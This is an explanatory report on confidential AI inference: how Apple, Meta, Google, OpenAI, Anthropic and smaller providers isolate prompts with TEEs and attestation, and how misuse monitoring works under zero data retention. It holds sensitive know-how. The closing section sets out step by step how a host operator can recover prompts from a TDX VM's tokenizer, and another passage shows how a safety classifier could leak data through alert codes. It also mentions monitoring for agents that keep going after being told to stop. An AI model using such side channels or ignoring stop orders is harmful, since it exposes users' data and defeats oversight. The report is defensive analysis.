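Suppose the doctor's hospital wants to summarise patient records on Azure's H100 machine. It takes a public model with 27 billion parameters and trains it further on its own records. At two bytes per parameter, the weights occupy 54 GB, leaving 40 GB of GPU memory for the KV cache and other data.

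The hospital builds a VM image with no remote login and records its expected measurement. It encrypts the adapted weights, because they could reveal details from the records, and keeps the key on a server in its own building. That server releases the key only after the VM passes attestation. The doctor's computer also verifies the VM before sending it any records.

If the hardware and the hospital's software work as intended, Microsoft can see:

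- the hospital's account, the size and location of the machine, and when it runs
- the addresses, size and timing of network traffic
- the encrypted disk, and when the VM reads from it or writes to it
- the VM's encrypted memory, including repeated values, because this machine's processor predates ciphertext hiding
- labels and timing around transfers to the GPU, which Gu and colleagues observed on an H100
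- anything that the hospital's software sends to the console or to an Azure logging service.

Microsoft's host software cannot directly read:

- prompts, patient records and answers inside the VM or the GPU's protected memory
- the KV cache and the decrypted weights
- the disk key and the private key for the TLS connection.

These lists depend on the hospital's choices. If the hospital moved the disk key to Azure's own key service to save effort, Microsoft might be able to decrypt the stored weights. If it turned on detailed request logging to investigate a fault and sent the logs to Azure, patient records could appear there in plaintext even though every attestation check still passed.

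## How do Apple, Meta and Google protect requests from consumer assistants?

Apple, Meta and Google each process some requests from phones on servers designed to keep out the company's own staff. All three also separate a request from its sender's identity, so that an attacker who breaks into one server cannot easily pick out a particular person's data. Apple has given outsiders the most to inspect. Meta relies on other companies' chips for its isolation, while Google's system depended heavily on Google's internal checks when it launched in November 2025. Users of these services have nothing to configure, unlike the hospital that rents a GPU, but the company that runs the servers also writes the software that checks them.

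### Apple's five requirements

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The original servers, called nodes, contain Apple's own chips and run a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the design.

Stateless computation means that a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards. The inference program deletes the data when it finishes. In case a bug leaves something behind, the node periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data. It also encrypts its data volume with a random key. The Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips, replaces this key at every restart without saving the old one, so anything a program wrote to the volume before the restart becomes unreadable.

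Apple also wants enforceable guarantees, meaning protection that does not depend on a policy or on equipment outside the node. The phone encrypts each request to the keys of specific nodes, so load balancers carry only ciphertext. A node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nothing can be added to the list while the node is running. This rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates machine code as it runs. Machine-learning software often uses this technique for speed, but it has been a steady source of security flaws.

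The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, prevents Apple's own engineers from opening a node and reading requests, even during an outage. A node has no remote login, debugger or general-purpose logging, and only records with fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave it.

Non-targetability means that an attacker who controls a few nodes cannot steer a chosen person's requests to those nodes. To target that person, the attacker would have to compromise much of the system, which Apple is more likely to notice.

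Finally, verifiable transparency lets researchers inspect the software and confirm that the production nodes run the same version. Apple records the measurement of every production build in a transparency log, and a phone sends data only to nodes whose attested measurement appears there. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry or when the related software update comes out, whichever is sooner. A harmful build could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

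### Hiding who sent a request

Apple calls its method of preventing targeting "target diffusion". The phone sends the load balancer only the information it needs to choose a suitable model, and nothing that identifies the user or device. The request also travels over Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a protocol that routes it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple's servers do not receive the address.

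Apple still has to reject requests from people who are not entitled to use the service. It does this with single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the server publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The phone chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends the server a disguised token b:

b = m × rᵉ mod N

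The server signs b by computing bᵈ mod N, the remainder when bᵈ is divided by N. The three numbers are related so that this remainder equals mᵈ × r mod N, and the phone can remove r to get mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on the original token.

Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the phone picks m = 5 and r = 2. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The server returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, and the phone divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ mod 33 = 5. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, the server cannot link them to the 7 and 28 it saw, because a different r would have given the server different numbers for the same 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and process the token further before signing it.

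The load balancer then gives the phone a small set of nodes, and the phone encrypts the request only for those. Since the load balancer does not receive the user's identity, it cannot direct a particular person's requests to compromised nodes. A single compromised node can decrypt only a small portion of requests.

None of this removes identifying details from the request itself. If the doctor asks an iPhone to rewrite a letter that includes a name and address, the node has to process both.

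### Apple's own chips compared with a confidential VM

A confidential VM needs memory encryption and access checks to guard against the host software on its server. An original PCC node has no untrusted host software, because all the code that can run on it is on Apple's signed list and is included in the attestation. Apple protects the data mainly by leaving out the tools that could copy it.

Apple's approach avoids many of the problems with confidential VMs, such as false interrupts from the hypervisor. But Apple makes the chip, signs the software and runs the servers, so no other company's hardware limits what Apple can do.

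Apple also accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access to a node might extract data during processing, so it tries to make such an attack expensive and hard to target. Apple photographs each node's components in high resolution before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process, and the node then receives a certificate that phones require. An assurance report by Apple (2026), which involved the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers the controls over this provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced its expansion to Google's data centres.

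### The 2024 criticisms and Apple's response

Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review published within days of Apple's announcement, praised the design but noted that attestation gives users only limited assurance when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. It also noted that outsiders had tested Apple's graphics chips less thoroughly for AI work than NVIDIA's. Apple's M2 processors, for example, were still vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let an attacker on the same device read another user's language-model output.

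Trail of Bits also objected that it did not know how much of Apple's proprietary software researchers would be able to study, what the permitted logs contained, or whether Apple would ever use PCC for training. Training would conflict with stateless computation because a model's weights retain traces of the data. Trail of Bits also doubted Apple's plan to detect a dishonest load balancer by auditing how it distributes requests. An attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a node could probably fake the distribution statistics unless the audit took place at the network level.

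In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced a detailed security guide and a research environment that runs slightly modified node software on a Mac. Researchers can use the environment to download each release, check the transparency log's consistency, send requests to demonstration models and alter the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published source code for several components, including the programs that check attestation and filter nodes' logs. It offers up to $1,000,000 for an attack that runs arbitrary code on a node remotely, and up to $250,000 for one that obtains a user's request data outside the protected system.

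These materials make Apple's claims about logging and data use much easier to check, although researchers still have to study most of the system as compiled programs. They do not address the objection about the keys on Apple's own hardware, because a researcher can confirm what a published build does but still relies on Apple's chips to report accurately which build is running.

### The extension to Google Cloud

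In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, the first outside Apple's own. The servers there handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools on the user's behalf. They have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode (Blackwell models, according to NVIDIA) and Titan, a Google security chip that serves as a root of trust.

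Apple counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the TCB, along with everything inside the VM, and applies its rules on transparency and administrator access to all of them. It therefore does not rely on TDX alone to keep out the host. The TCB is larger than an ordinary confidential VM's, but the system is not necessarily weaker, because TDX still isolates the VM and an administrator should also have no way to run a side-channel attack from the host.

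Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, which makes it harder for an attacker to add a tampered machine. Software attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised must also trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who stole one vendor's signing key would still have to get past the other vendor's hardware. Apple's announcement does not list the pairs, but Intel's TDX and Google's Titan would be a natural pair for the processor's software.

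Other measures limit the damage from a malicious request. A dedicated process with its own restricted view of the system reads incoming network data first. The attested keys are in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input, so taking over the inference program should not be enough to steal them. The system also replaces the shared inference software after a short time, though Apple's announcement does not say how long. Replacing it removes leftover data and forces an intruder to break in again.

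Google hosts the machines but cannot choose their software alone, because Apple's devices trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The 2024 objection about attestation keys is also somewhat weaker for these servers, because Apple no longer makes all the hardware that attests to the software.

It is unclear how much of this is in place as of December 2026. Apple said in June that the protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as still growing, with Apple's own servers running in parallel. It is also unclear which protections were missing during the summer and whether all of them had arrived by the end of the preview.

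Apple promised to publish all the programs, release research tools, let researchers use live nodes in a special mode through its bounty programme, and update its security guide later in 2026. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, shows that Apple expanded the guide on 7 July to describe eight design principles. The record's summary does not mention Google Cloud. Apple edited the guide again in August, but it is unclear whether the promised Google Cloud material has appeared or whether researchers have access to live nodes. Without that material and access, outsiders have to rely largely on Apple's own claims about the new protections.

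### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta normally cannot read the messages its servers carry, but a model needs the unencrypted text to summarize them. Private Processing, which is opt-in, runs the model on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Before connecting, the phone checks AMD's attestation and the Cloudflare log proof.

Like Apple, Meta uses OHTTP and blinded tokens to separate a request from the person who sent it. In the Trail of Bits audit that found the attestation flaws, Hess and colleagues also reported two medium-severity ways to identify users by changing keys, one in the credential service and one in OHTTP. If a server gave one person a public key that nobody else received, it could recognise that person whenever the key was used. Blind signatures don't prevent this, so phones need a way to confirm that everyone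 gets the same key. The audit also found that a malicious credential server could return invalid signatures on blinded tokens.

Meta had fixed all three by the final report. It left targeting by region possible, which is much less precise than targeting an individual but could matter in a place with few users.

The public evidence is mainly the log entries and audit reports from two outside firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group. The VM images were not fully reproducible when Trail of Bits finished its audit, so researchers could not connect the running software to its source code from the log alone.

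### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute to run its Gemini models for features that handle sensitive data, such as messages and the contents of a phone's screen. Pixel owners can see in their network logs when their phone has used it.

A request first reaches a front-end server, which passes it to a group of servers that choose where to run the model. Another set of servers then filters the model's answer for breaches of Google's policies and for copyrighted material. All these servers use AMD's SEV-SNP. The model runs on Google's TPUs.

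Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report on NCC Group's review, which took 100 person-days. They describe how Google divides information about a request among several parties:

| Party | What it sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's credential server | The device's certificate and a blinded token | The request |
| Relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly | The phone's internet address and encrypted traffic | The readable request |
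| Google's inference server | The request | The phone's address and certificate |

The phone sets up a new session for each prompt, so Google should not be able to tell from the session whether two prompts came from the same person. But Google and a relay company could identify users if they worked together. Anderson and colleagues think a court order is the most likely way that would happen.

Timing is a more practical weakness because a lone insider might exploit it, probably without being noticed. If only one phone requests a credential just before a prompt arrives, the prompt almost certainly came from that phone. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents could also become recognisable. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. NCC Group rated the overall risk as medium and the chance of successful exploitation as low.

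The phone's check on the server was weaker in Google's system than in Apple's or Meta's when NCC Group examined it. The phone encrypts data with a built-in public key, so only a server with access to the matching private key can read it. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key and lets a front-end server use it only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after verifying the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google's systems to approve the server and does not itself compare the server's software with a public record.

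This protects users well against a rogue administrator, who would have to defeat several separately managed systems, but not against Google as a whole, which could make Borg Prime approve a front-end server that copies every request. Anderson and colleagues regard this power as unavoidable because Google also designs the TPUs that process the plaintext. They are right about the TPUs, but secretly altering a chip is harder than issuing a false token, and a public check by the phone would expose the false token.

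The review also had limits. It excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps. To show that a crash would not save users' data, Google crashed three programs while the reviewers watched on a shared screen. The reviewers reported 11 findings, none above medium risk. At the time, Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves, and an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify them.

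### What Google means by protected TPUs

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the privacy and security of its "hardened TPU platform" as comparable to those of a typical TEE. Google also calls the platform a Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Google added the necessary hardware security to Trillium, its sixth generation of TPUs. The platform runs only programs that have passed attestation, which starts from a Titan chip, and administrators cannot log in or run commands on it.

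The phrase therefore refers to a locked-down server with verified software, closer to an original PCC node than to a confidential VM. The same document mentions memory encryption as a general protection for the system, but does not establish that the TPU encrypts its own memory. No independent chip maker vouches for the TPU the way AMD does for the other servers.

In November 2026, Google and AMD presented the TPU 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, TechRadar reported. This description is further evidence that the TPUs already in Private AI Compute lacked that protection, although the companies may have meant only systems that customers can rent. It is unclear whether Private AI Compute will move to the new system.

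### Google's planned memory

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a way for an assistant to remember information across a user's devices. Private AI Compute previously erased all context at the end of a task. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that each user will have an encrypted database with keys held only on that user's devices. When the assistant needs the information, an enclave will decrypt it temporarily, process the request, save any new context and encrypt everything again.

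An attacker who copied the stored database would get only ciphertext. But the enclave must be able to decrypt the data while it works, so someone who broke into it then might read months of accumulated context rather than a single request. Apple requires stateless computation, which rules out this kind of storage on its nodes.

Pogorelec reports that Google also revised its technical brief, released the results of an outside audit and opened a public log of its server software that is designed to resist tampering. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of the memory system among its work. Google also says devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If phones check the software against the public log themselves, this would remove much of the weakness in the 2025 design.

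### How the three services compare

| | Apple, own chips | Apple on Google Cloud | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple silicon | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs |
| Who should be unable to read requests | Everyone except the user, including Apple | The same, and Google | Everyone except the user, including Meta | Everyone except the user, including Google |
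| What the phone checks | Attested software against a public log | Apple's approval of the software | AMD's attestation and a log proof signed by Cloudflare | In 2025, a key controlled by Google; software check announced in 2026 |
| Public evidence | Programs, some source code, research tools | Promised; publication unclear | Log and two audits | Hashes and one audit in 2025; software record and another audit in 2026 |
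| What remains exposed | Apple's control of chips and signing | Flaws shared by the vendors' hardware or in approved software | Flaws in AMD's or NVIDIA's hardware, and collusion with Cloudflare | In the 2025 design, a decision by Google as a whole, and links through timing |

Apple, Meta and Google use similar methods to make it hard to single out one person. Apple also encrypts each request for only a few nodes, so an attacker who breaks in gets only a small and largely random share of requests. Google's short sessions make it harder to link a person's prompts to one another.

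Apple's original service allows the most public inspection because researchers can run the software without asking for access to Apple's internal systems. Meta's design has an advantage in protecting data from the company itself because AMD and NVIDIA make the hardware that isolates the data and signs the reports, so Meta cannot simply forge them. Apple's servers at Google offer a similar separation if Apple has delivered what it promised.

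In each case, users must also trust the company's software on the phone, because a log of server software would not show a phone update that skipped the check.

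## What do companies that sell access to models offer, and can they still detect misuse?

Several small companies already sell confidential inference with openly published models, and OpenAI began testing it with its own closed models in November 2026. Anthropic has published a design but has not released a product. All of them could still look for misuse, because a program inside the protected system can read a prompt and report a problem without showing anyone the text. But the provider learns something from the report, and also from the customer's account, the bill and any outside tools the model uses.

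### OpenAI's Private Inference

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. According to a Chinese news report's summary of the product page, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), OpenAI combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. OpenAI lists the service as an alpha, an early test version, and has not set a price. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, adds that prompts and answers stay encrypted in "attested confidential environments" and that companies can register for an API preview.

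OpenAI's current test covers only business customers. The company says it is adding confidential-computing capacity for a much wider release, but has given no date. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* mentions private inference and storage for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices.

As of December 2026, it is unclear which chips the service uses, whether the prompt stays encrypted until it enters the TEE, and whether the customer's own software can check the attestation before sending anything. It is also unclear whether OpenAI publishes the measurements or any of the code, without which attestation would not protect the customer from OpenAI itself.

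Anthropic's confidential-inference system, which uses a small trusted loader, is still only a design. *OpenPcc* (2026), a June paper that proposes its own open system, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. In November, Miller reported OpenAI's test but still cited only a white paper from Anthropic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider the model's secrecy only during inference, so a thief who copied the weights from an insecure backup would bypass every protection they propose.

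### Why open-weight services can publish more

NEAR AI, Phala, Venice and Tinfoil offer confidential access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The only secrets on their servers are the users' data and the keys that protect it, so the companies can publish the serving program, its configuration and the identity of the model for outsiders to compare with the attestation. NEAR AI, for example, keeps its server configurations in a public repository. Miller says the company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all.

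A closed-model company also has to protect its weights, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without paying. It can do this by releasing the decryption key only after attestation, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes for proprietary models. The company's serving code is also sensitive, because it may reveal how the model is built or how the company runs it cheaply.

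This keeps the weights from the cloud company, but the user still needs some assurance about what the secret code does with a prompt. Outside reviewers who have read the code could provide it, as could a small public program that controls everything leaving the TEE. The public program requires less trust from the user, but it works only if it can block every route out of the TEE.

### The services compared

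Cohere's Model Vault is closer to OpenAI's service than to the open-weight ones, because Cohere sells models it develops itself. Its encrypted service keeps the prompt as ciphertext until it reaches the TEE, but it is unclear how much of the code outsiders can inspect.

Phala sells access to its own servers and to those of several competitors, including NEAR AI and Tinfoil. Phala's *Private Inference* describes two connections, from the client to Phala's gateway and from the gateway to the confidential VM that runs the model. Attestation covers the encryption key at each end. Whichever provider answers, the customer gets evidence in the same format: a report on the gateway, a signed receipt and a reference to the attested session with the model server. The customer doesn't have to write a separate check for each provider, but the gateway's software becomes part of the trusted computing base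 (TCB).

Venice offers several levels of protection. According to the website Own Your Mind, its Private mode removes the user's identity before forwarding the prompt, but the company running the GPU receives the text unencrypted, and only a policy forbids it to keep a copy. In March 2026 Venice added two stronger modes, one based on TEEs and one with end-to-end encryption. Both NEAR AI and Phala supply servers for the encrypted service, so a customer needs to know which mode is on and which company runs the server.

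Tinfoil sells an API and a chat application that costs $20 a month. Users can verify the server in their browser. Tinfoil's *Private AI Built on Secure Hardware* mentions transparency logs for the software. When the chat application searches the web, it sends the query outside the TEE.

| Service | Hardware | Who should be unable to read prompts | How a client checks | Public code or evidence | What lies outside the protection |
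|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Private Inference, alpha | Confidential hardware; chips unclear | OpenAI's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Account and billing data, outside tools |
| Cohere Model Vault | TEE; chips unclear | Cohere and the network | Attestation before encrypting | Unclear | What Cohere's code inside the TEE does |
| NEAR AI | Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs | NEAR AI and the server's owner | Client compares the evidence with approved values | Code, configurations and a public record of changes | Flaws in the serving software |
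| Phala | Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs | Phala and the server's owner | Gateway report, receipt and session reference | Open-source code and attestation evidence | Supporting systems such as monitoring |
| Venice, TEE and encrypted modes | Mainly other companies' TEEs | Venice and the server's operator | Attestation obtained through Venice | Partly the server operators' evidence | A flaw that Miller reports could expose answers to Venice |
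| Tinfoil | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | Everyone except the user | Tools in the browser and client | Open-source code and a transparency log | Web searches |

### How an outside reviewer grades them

Miller also runs a public dashboard called *Is private inference real yet?* Every day, a program requests attestation evidence from several providers and scores it on eight points, including whether it contains a fresh nonce, whether it covers the server's encryption key and whether the GPU has attested. Because a program cannot recognise every backdoor, the dashboard also gives a verdict based on human review. The version of 13 May 2026 rated services Stage 1 if they met the review's requirements and Stage 0 if they had a serious gap.

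| Provider | Verdict on 13 May 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, used with a strict client | Stage 1 | Software changes appear on a public blockchain, and the client rejects them until someone approves them |
| Phala's models, sold through RedPill | Stage 0 | The operating system lets the operator log in |
| Chutes' models, sold through RedPill | Stage 0 | The evidence includes neither the GPU's report nor the software's hash |
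| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | Reviewers found that the settings the operator controls do not affect prompts |
| Venice | Between Stage 0 and Stage 1 for its servers | The result depends on which company runs the server |

Phala's grade shows how a server can pass attestation and still leave prompts exposed. Phala was using a development version of its operating system, and a start-up script installed a login key chosen by the operator. The measurement covered that script, so the hardware reported the software accurately, but anyone with the key could still log in to the machine. Switching to the production version, which disables logins, would have prevented this.

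NEAR AI reached Stage 1 partly because of the customer's software. Its gateway had no list of approved programs, so it would accept any up-to-date TDX machine. The strict client, a version of Hermes, stores the approved values itself and refuses to connect if they change. It also checks that the model's name matches the one requested. On 5 May that check detected a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 going to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An ordinary client would have accepted the answer.

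The automated scores were much worse than the verdicts. Only one of the 22 entries, a Venice model running on NEAR AI's servers, passed every check that applied to it. All six probes of Tinfoil returned no usable evidence, two of them because of connection errors, so its Stage 1 verdict depended on the human review. Even the passes deserve some caution, because the dashboard used a Phala library that read signed tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures, so it might have accepted a forged token.

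The grades are almost seven months old, and they never measured the security of the whole service. NEAR AI had its Stage 1 grade long before an intruder exploited its serving software in November. Miller wrote that month that the only professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI and Phala was zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, the open-source system both rely on. Miller also knew of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (payment to researchers for reporting flaws) that covered this software.

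The dashboard also criticised Venice's written instructions for AI agents, which left out the standard verification steps. An agent that followed them would trust whichever server answered first. Customers can therefore lose much of the benefit of attestation because of poor documentation, even if the server is sound.

### Why unreadable prompts make monitoring harder

Model providers look for customers who use their models to plan cyberattacks or do other serious harm. If a single prompt reveals the misuse, a classifier inside the TEE can block it without anyone having to read or store the prompt. Misuse is harder to detect when it is spread across several requests. In an example from The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, each request looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest someone is preparing an attack.

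To detect such a pattern, a system has to store some information between requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Storing either the full text or only a summary conflicts with the simplest form of privacy, in which the server keeps nothing after each answer. The provider therefore has to decide where to store the information, who may read it and what happens after an alert.

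In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract from OpenAI, Tetali argues that safety does not require broad access to users' data, because encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety checks while limiting who sees the data. This seems right for automated checks, but it is harder to see how it would work when a person has to read some of the data to judge an ambiguous case.

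### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which it announced in August 2026 for business and API customers with zero data retention. The existing checks for these customers examine one interaction at a time. OpenAI describes the new system as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys.
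2. Automated systems examine related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, or an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides from this signal whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share the text if it wants to appeal.

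"Zero data retention" here means only that OpenAI keeps no copy of the prompts. As of November 2026, OpenAI required customers who use the system with zero data retention to set up their own storage for them. A hospital that joined would need to protect a growing archive of prompts, which an intruder in its systems could steal.

Customer-controlled keys protect the archive in storage, but the automated system needs the readable text during a review. A TEE could shield that text from administrators, but OpenAI's August announcement describes storage, encryption and access rules without mentioning one. Miller cites the white paper on Private Safety Processing as a forerunner of OpenAI's private inference, which suggests the two are connected, but whether the review runs in a TEE today is unclear.

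The arrangement also makes false alerts harder to correct. Suppose a hospital's infectious-disease laboratory asks a series of legitimate questions about a dangerous virus and triggers an alert. OpenAI's staff cannot check the alert by reading the questions. The laboratory can explain itself, but it may feel forced to disclose the text if OpenAI has threatened to suspend its account. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer, as it would in this case.

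Dishonest customers are a bigger problem. OpenAI wants to catch attackers who coordinate across accounts, but each customer's archive is separate and has its own key, which makes it difficult to compare what two customers wrote. OpenAI could still compare their alerts. If the customer is the attacker, they also control the evidence and might delete it or refuse to hand it over. OpenAI could suspend any customer whose storage stopped working, but its announcement doesn't say whether it would. The system is probably better at catching a rogue employee or a misbehaving agent in an honest company than a company set up to cause harm.

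### Anthropic's retention rule and its replacement

Anthropic first took the opposite approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Axios reported were subject to a 30-day retention rule. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case itself with the customer. Retained text lets investigators check whether a classifier was right and search earlier conversations for newly discovered kinds of attack. However, a thief could steal that month of sensitive text, or a court could demand it.

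In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which is much closer to OpenAI's approach. According to 凤凰网, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, without Anthropic's staff reading the content. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

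Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in stages and make it fully available later in the autumn. It is unclear whether Anthropic met that target, how long customers must keep the data, whether EFS exempts every customer from the 30-day rule, and whether Anthropic receives any signal of its own. If only the customer received the alert, nobody else would learn about a malicious customer's misuse.

OpenAI has two other arrangements for when it withdraws zero data retention from a model or customer. Under Private Retention, it keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and people may not review the logs unless the law requires it. This exception suggests that someone can decrypt them. Automated systems may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for severe risks, its staff may read content that a classifier has flagged.

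*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests asking what a company does with data, where it stores the data and for how long. These questions don't cover what the company can read while the model is running.

| Arrangement | Type of protection | Where the content is kept | Who at the provider may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
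| OpenAI Private Inference | TEE | Unclear | Nobody, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI zero data retention | Policy | Nowhere after processing, with exceptions | Nobody, except for some flagged images |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Customer-controlled storage; use of a TEE unclear | With the customer | Nobody, except for some flagged images |
| OpenAI Private Retention | Encrypted storage and policy | With OpenAI | Staff only where the law requires it, or for some flagged images |
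| OpenAI Safety Retention | Policy | With OpenAI, if flagged | Staff who review flagged content |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Policy | With Anthropic | Unclear; investigators, by Gogia's account |
| Anthropic's EFS | Customer-controlled storage | With the customer | Nobody, according to Anthropic |

### Does the provider really see nothing?

The provider still sees some information even when the TEE works exactly as intended, though advertising for these services can give the impression that it sees nothing. If the doctor's hospital joined the Private Inference test, OpenAI would know that the hospital is a customer, because it has to send a bill, and would see the size and timing of requests. Apple can hide who sent a request because its phones use anonymous credentials, but a company that charges by use and suspends accounts after an alert can't easily do the same.

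OpenAI distinguishes customer content from system data. For its API in general, system data includes account details, profiles of employees who use the service directly, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. It also includes structured output schemas, which specify the fields a model's answer must contain. A schema with fields for HIV status and viral load would reveal what the hospital was working on, even if OpenAI never saw any patient's results. It is unclear whether Private Inference hides these schemas.

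Safety signals reveal less, provided that the classifier works as intended. Suppose each request can produce either no alert or an alert in one of ten categories at one of three levels of severity. There are 31 possible results, so each can carry at most log₂ 31 bits, or about five. A classifier that works as intended would almost always return "no alert". But one designed to leak data could use the results as a code and send out about 600 bytes, roughly a paragraph of text, over 1,000 requests. The hospital might notice many strange alerts, but only if it received the same ones as OpenAI.

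Even if a classifier outputs only a short signal, a provider could also set it to look for the wrong things, such as prompts that mention a competitor. The attestation would therefore have to cover the classifier and its rules, and someone independent would have to read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* rightly includes abuse-monitoring systems among the things users still have to trust.

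Outside tools are a larger gap. If the model uses a remote MCP server, a service that gives it access to another company's data or software, whatever it sends there falls under that company's retention policy. Retention also varies among OpenAI's own features. Its code-running tool may keep temporary files until the session's container expires. Its separate files service is not eligible for zero data retention, and files uploaded there remain until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date. A patient's scan that a hospital uploads through this service could therefore remain in ordinary storage even if the hospital protects every prompt.

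The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so its staff review flagged images even from customers with zero data retention. If the same rule applies to Private Inference, the program inside the TEE must be able to send out a readable image. OpenAI staff could then see a paediatrician's clinical photograph that the scanner flagged by mistake, so a hospital should ask how the review works before sending such photographs.

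## What can an operator learn through software alone?

An operator who controls the host can recover much of a prompt from a confidential VM without touching the hardware or breaking the encryption. Researchers have done this in the laboratory on Intel TDX, with serving software whose memory accesses depended on the text. Researchers have also built working substitutes for small image classifiers protected by AMD's SEV. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a host recovering a prompt or weights from an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, but the GPU does not protect the steps a service runs on the CPU.

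Each attack exploits a power that the hardware leaves to the host:

- The host manages memory, so it can make a page unavailable and wait for the page fault that occurs when the VM tries to use it.
- The host and the VM share the processor's caches, so the host can test which data the VM has used recently.
- The host schedules the VM, so it can try to interrupt it after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping.
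- On some AMD systems the host can read the VM's ciphertext and notice when a value repeats.
- The host delivers interrupts, so it can send false ones.
- The host controls parts of the cache and memory set-up, so it may be able to make the VM use old or altered data.

An operator who watches pages and caches can learn which addresses a program uses, but not what they contain. The program leaks a secret this way only if the secret affects which addresses it uses.

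### Recovering a prompt from the tokenizer

The tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table of the model's vocabulary. The entry for "Hello" stays at the same address until the program restarts, so an operator who sees a lookup end at that entry can tell that the prompt contains "Hello". *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a complete attack on TDX that uses this leak.

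TDX does not let the host edit the VM's address map, but it does let the host block and unblock pages, which the host needs to do when it moves a running VM to another server. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The host blocks the pages that hold the vocabulary.
2. When the tokenizer touches one, the processor stops the VM and tells the host which page it was. The host unblocks that page, blocks another that the tokenizer always uses after a lookup, and lets the VM continue.
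3. The VM soon stops at the other page. The host then checks which 64-byte lines of the vocabulary page are in the cache.
4. The host repeats this for every lookup and joins the pieces of text.

The host needs the cache check because each page holds about 59 tokens. For the check, it reads the same physical address without the VM's key. The read returns only zeros, but it takes longer if the VM has used that cache line.

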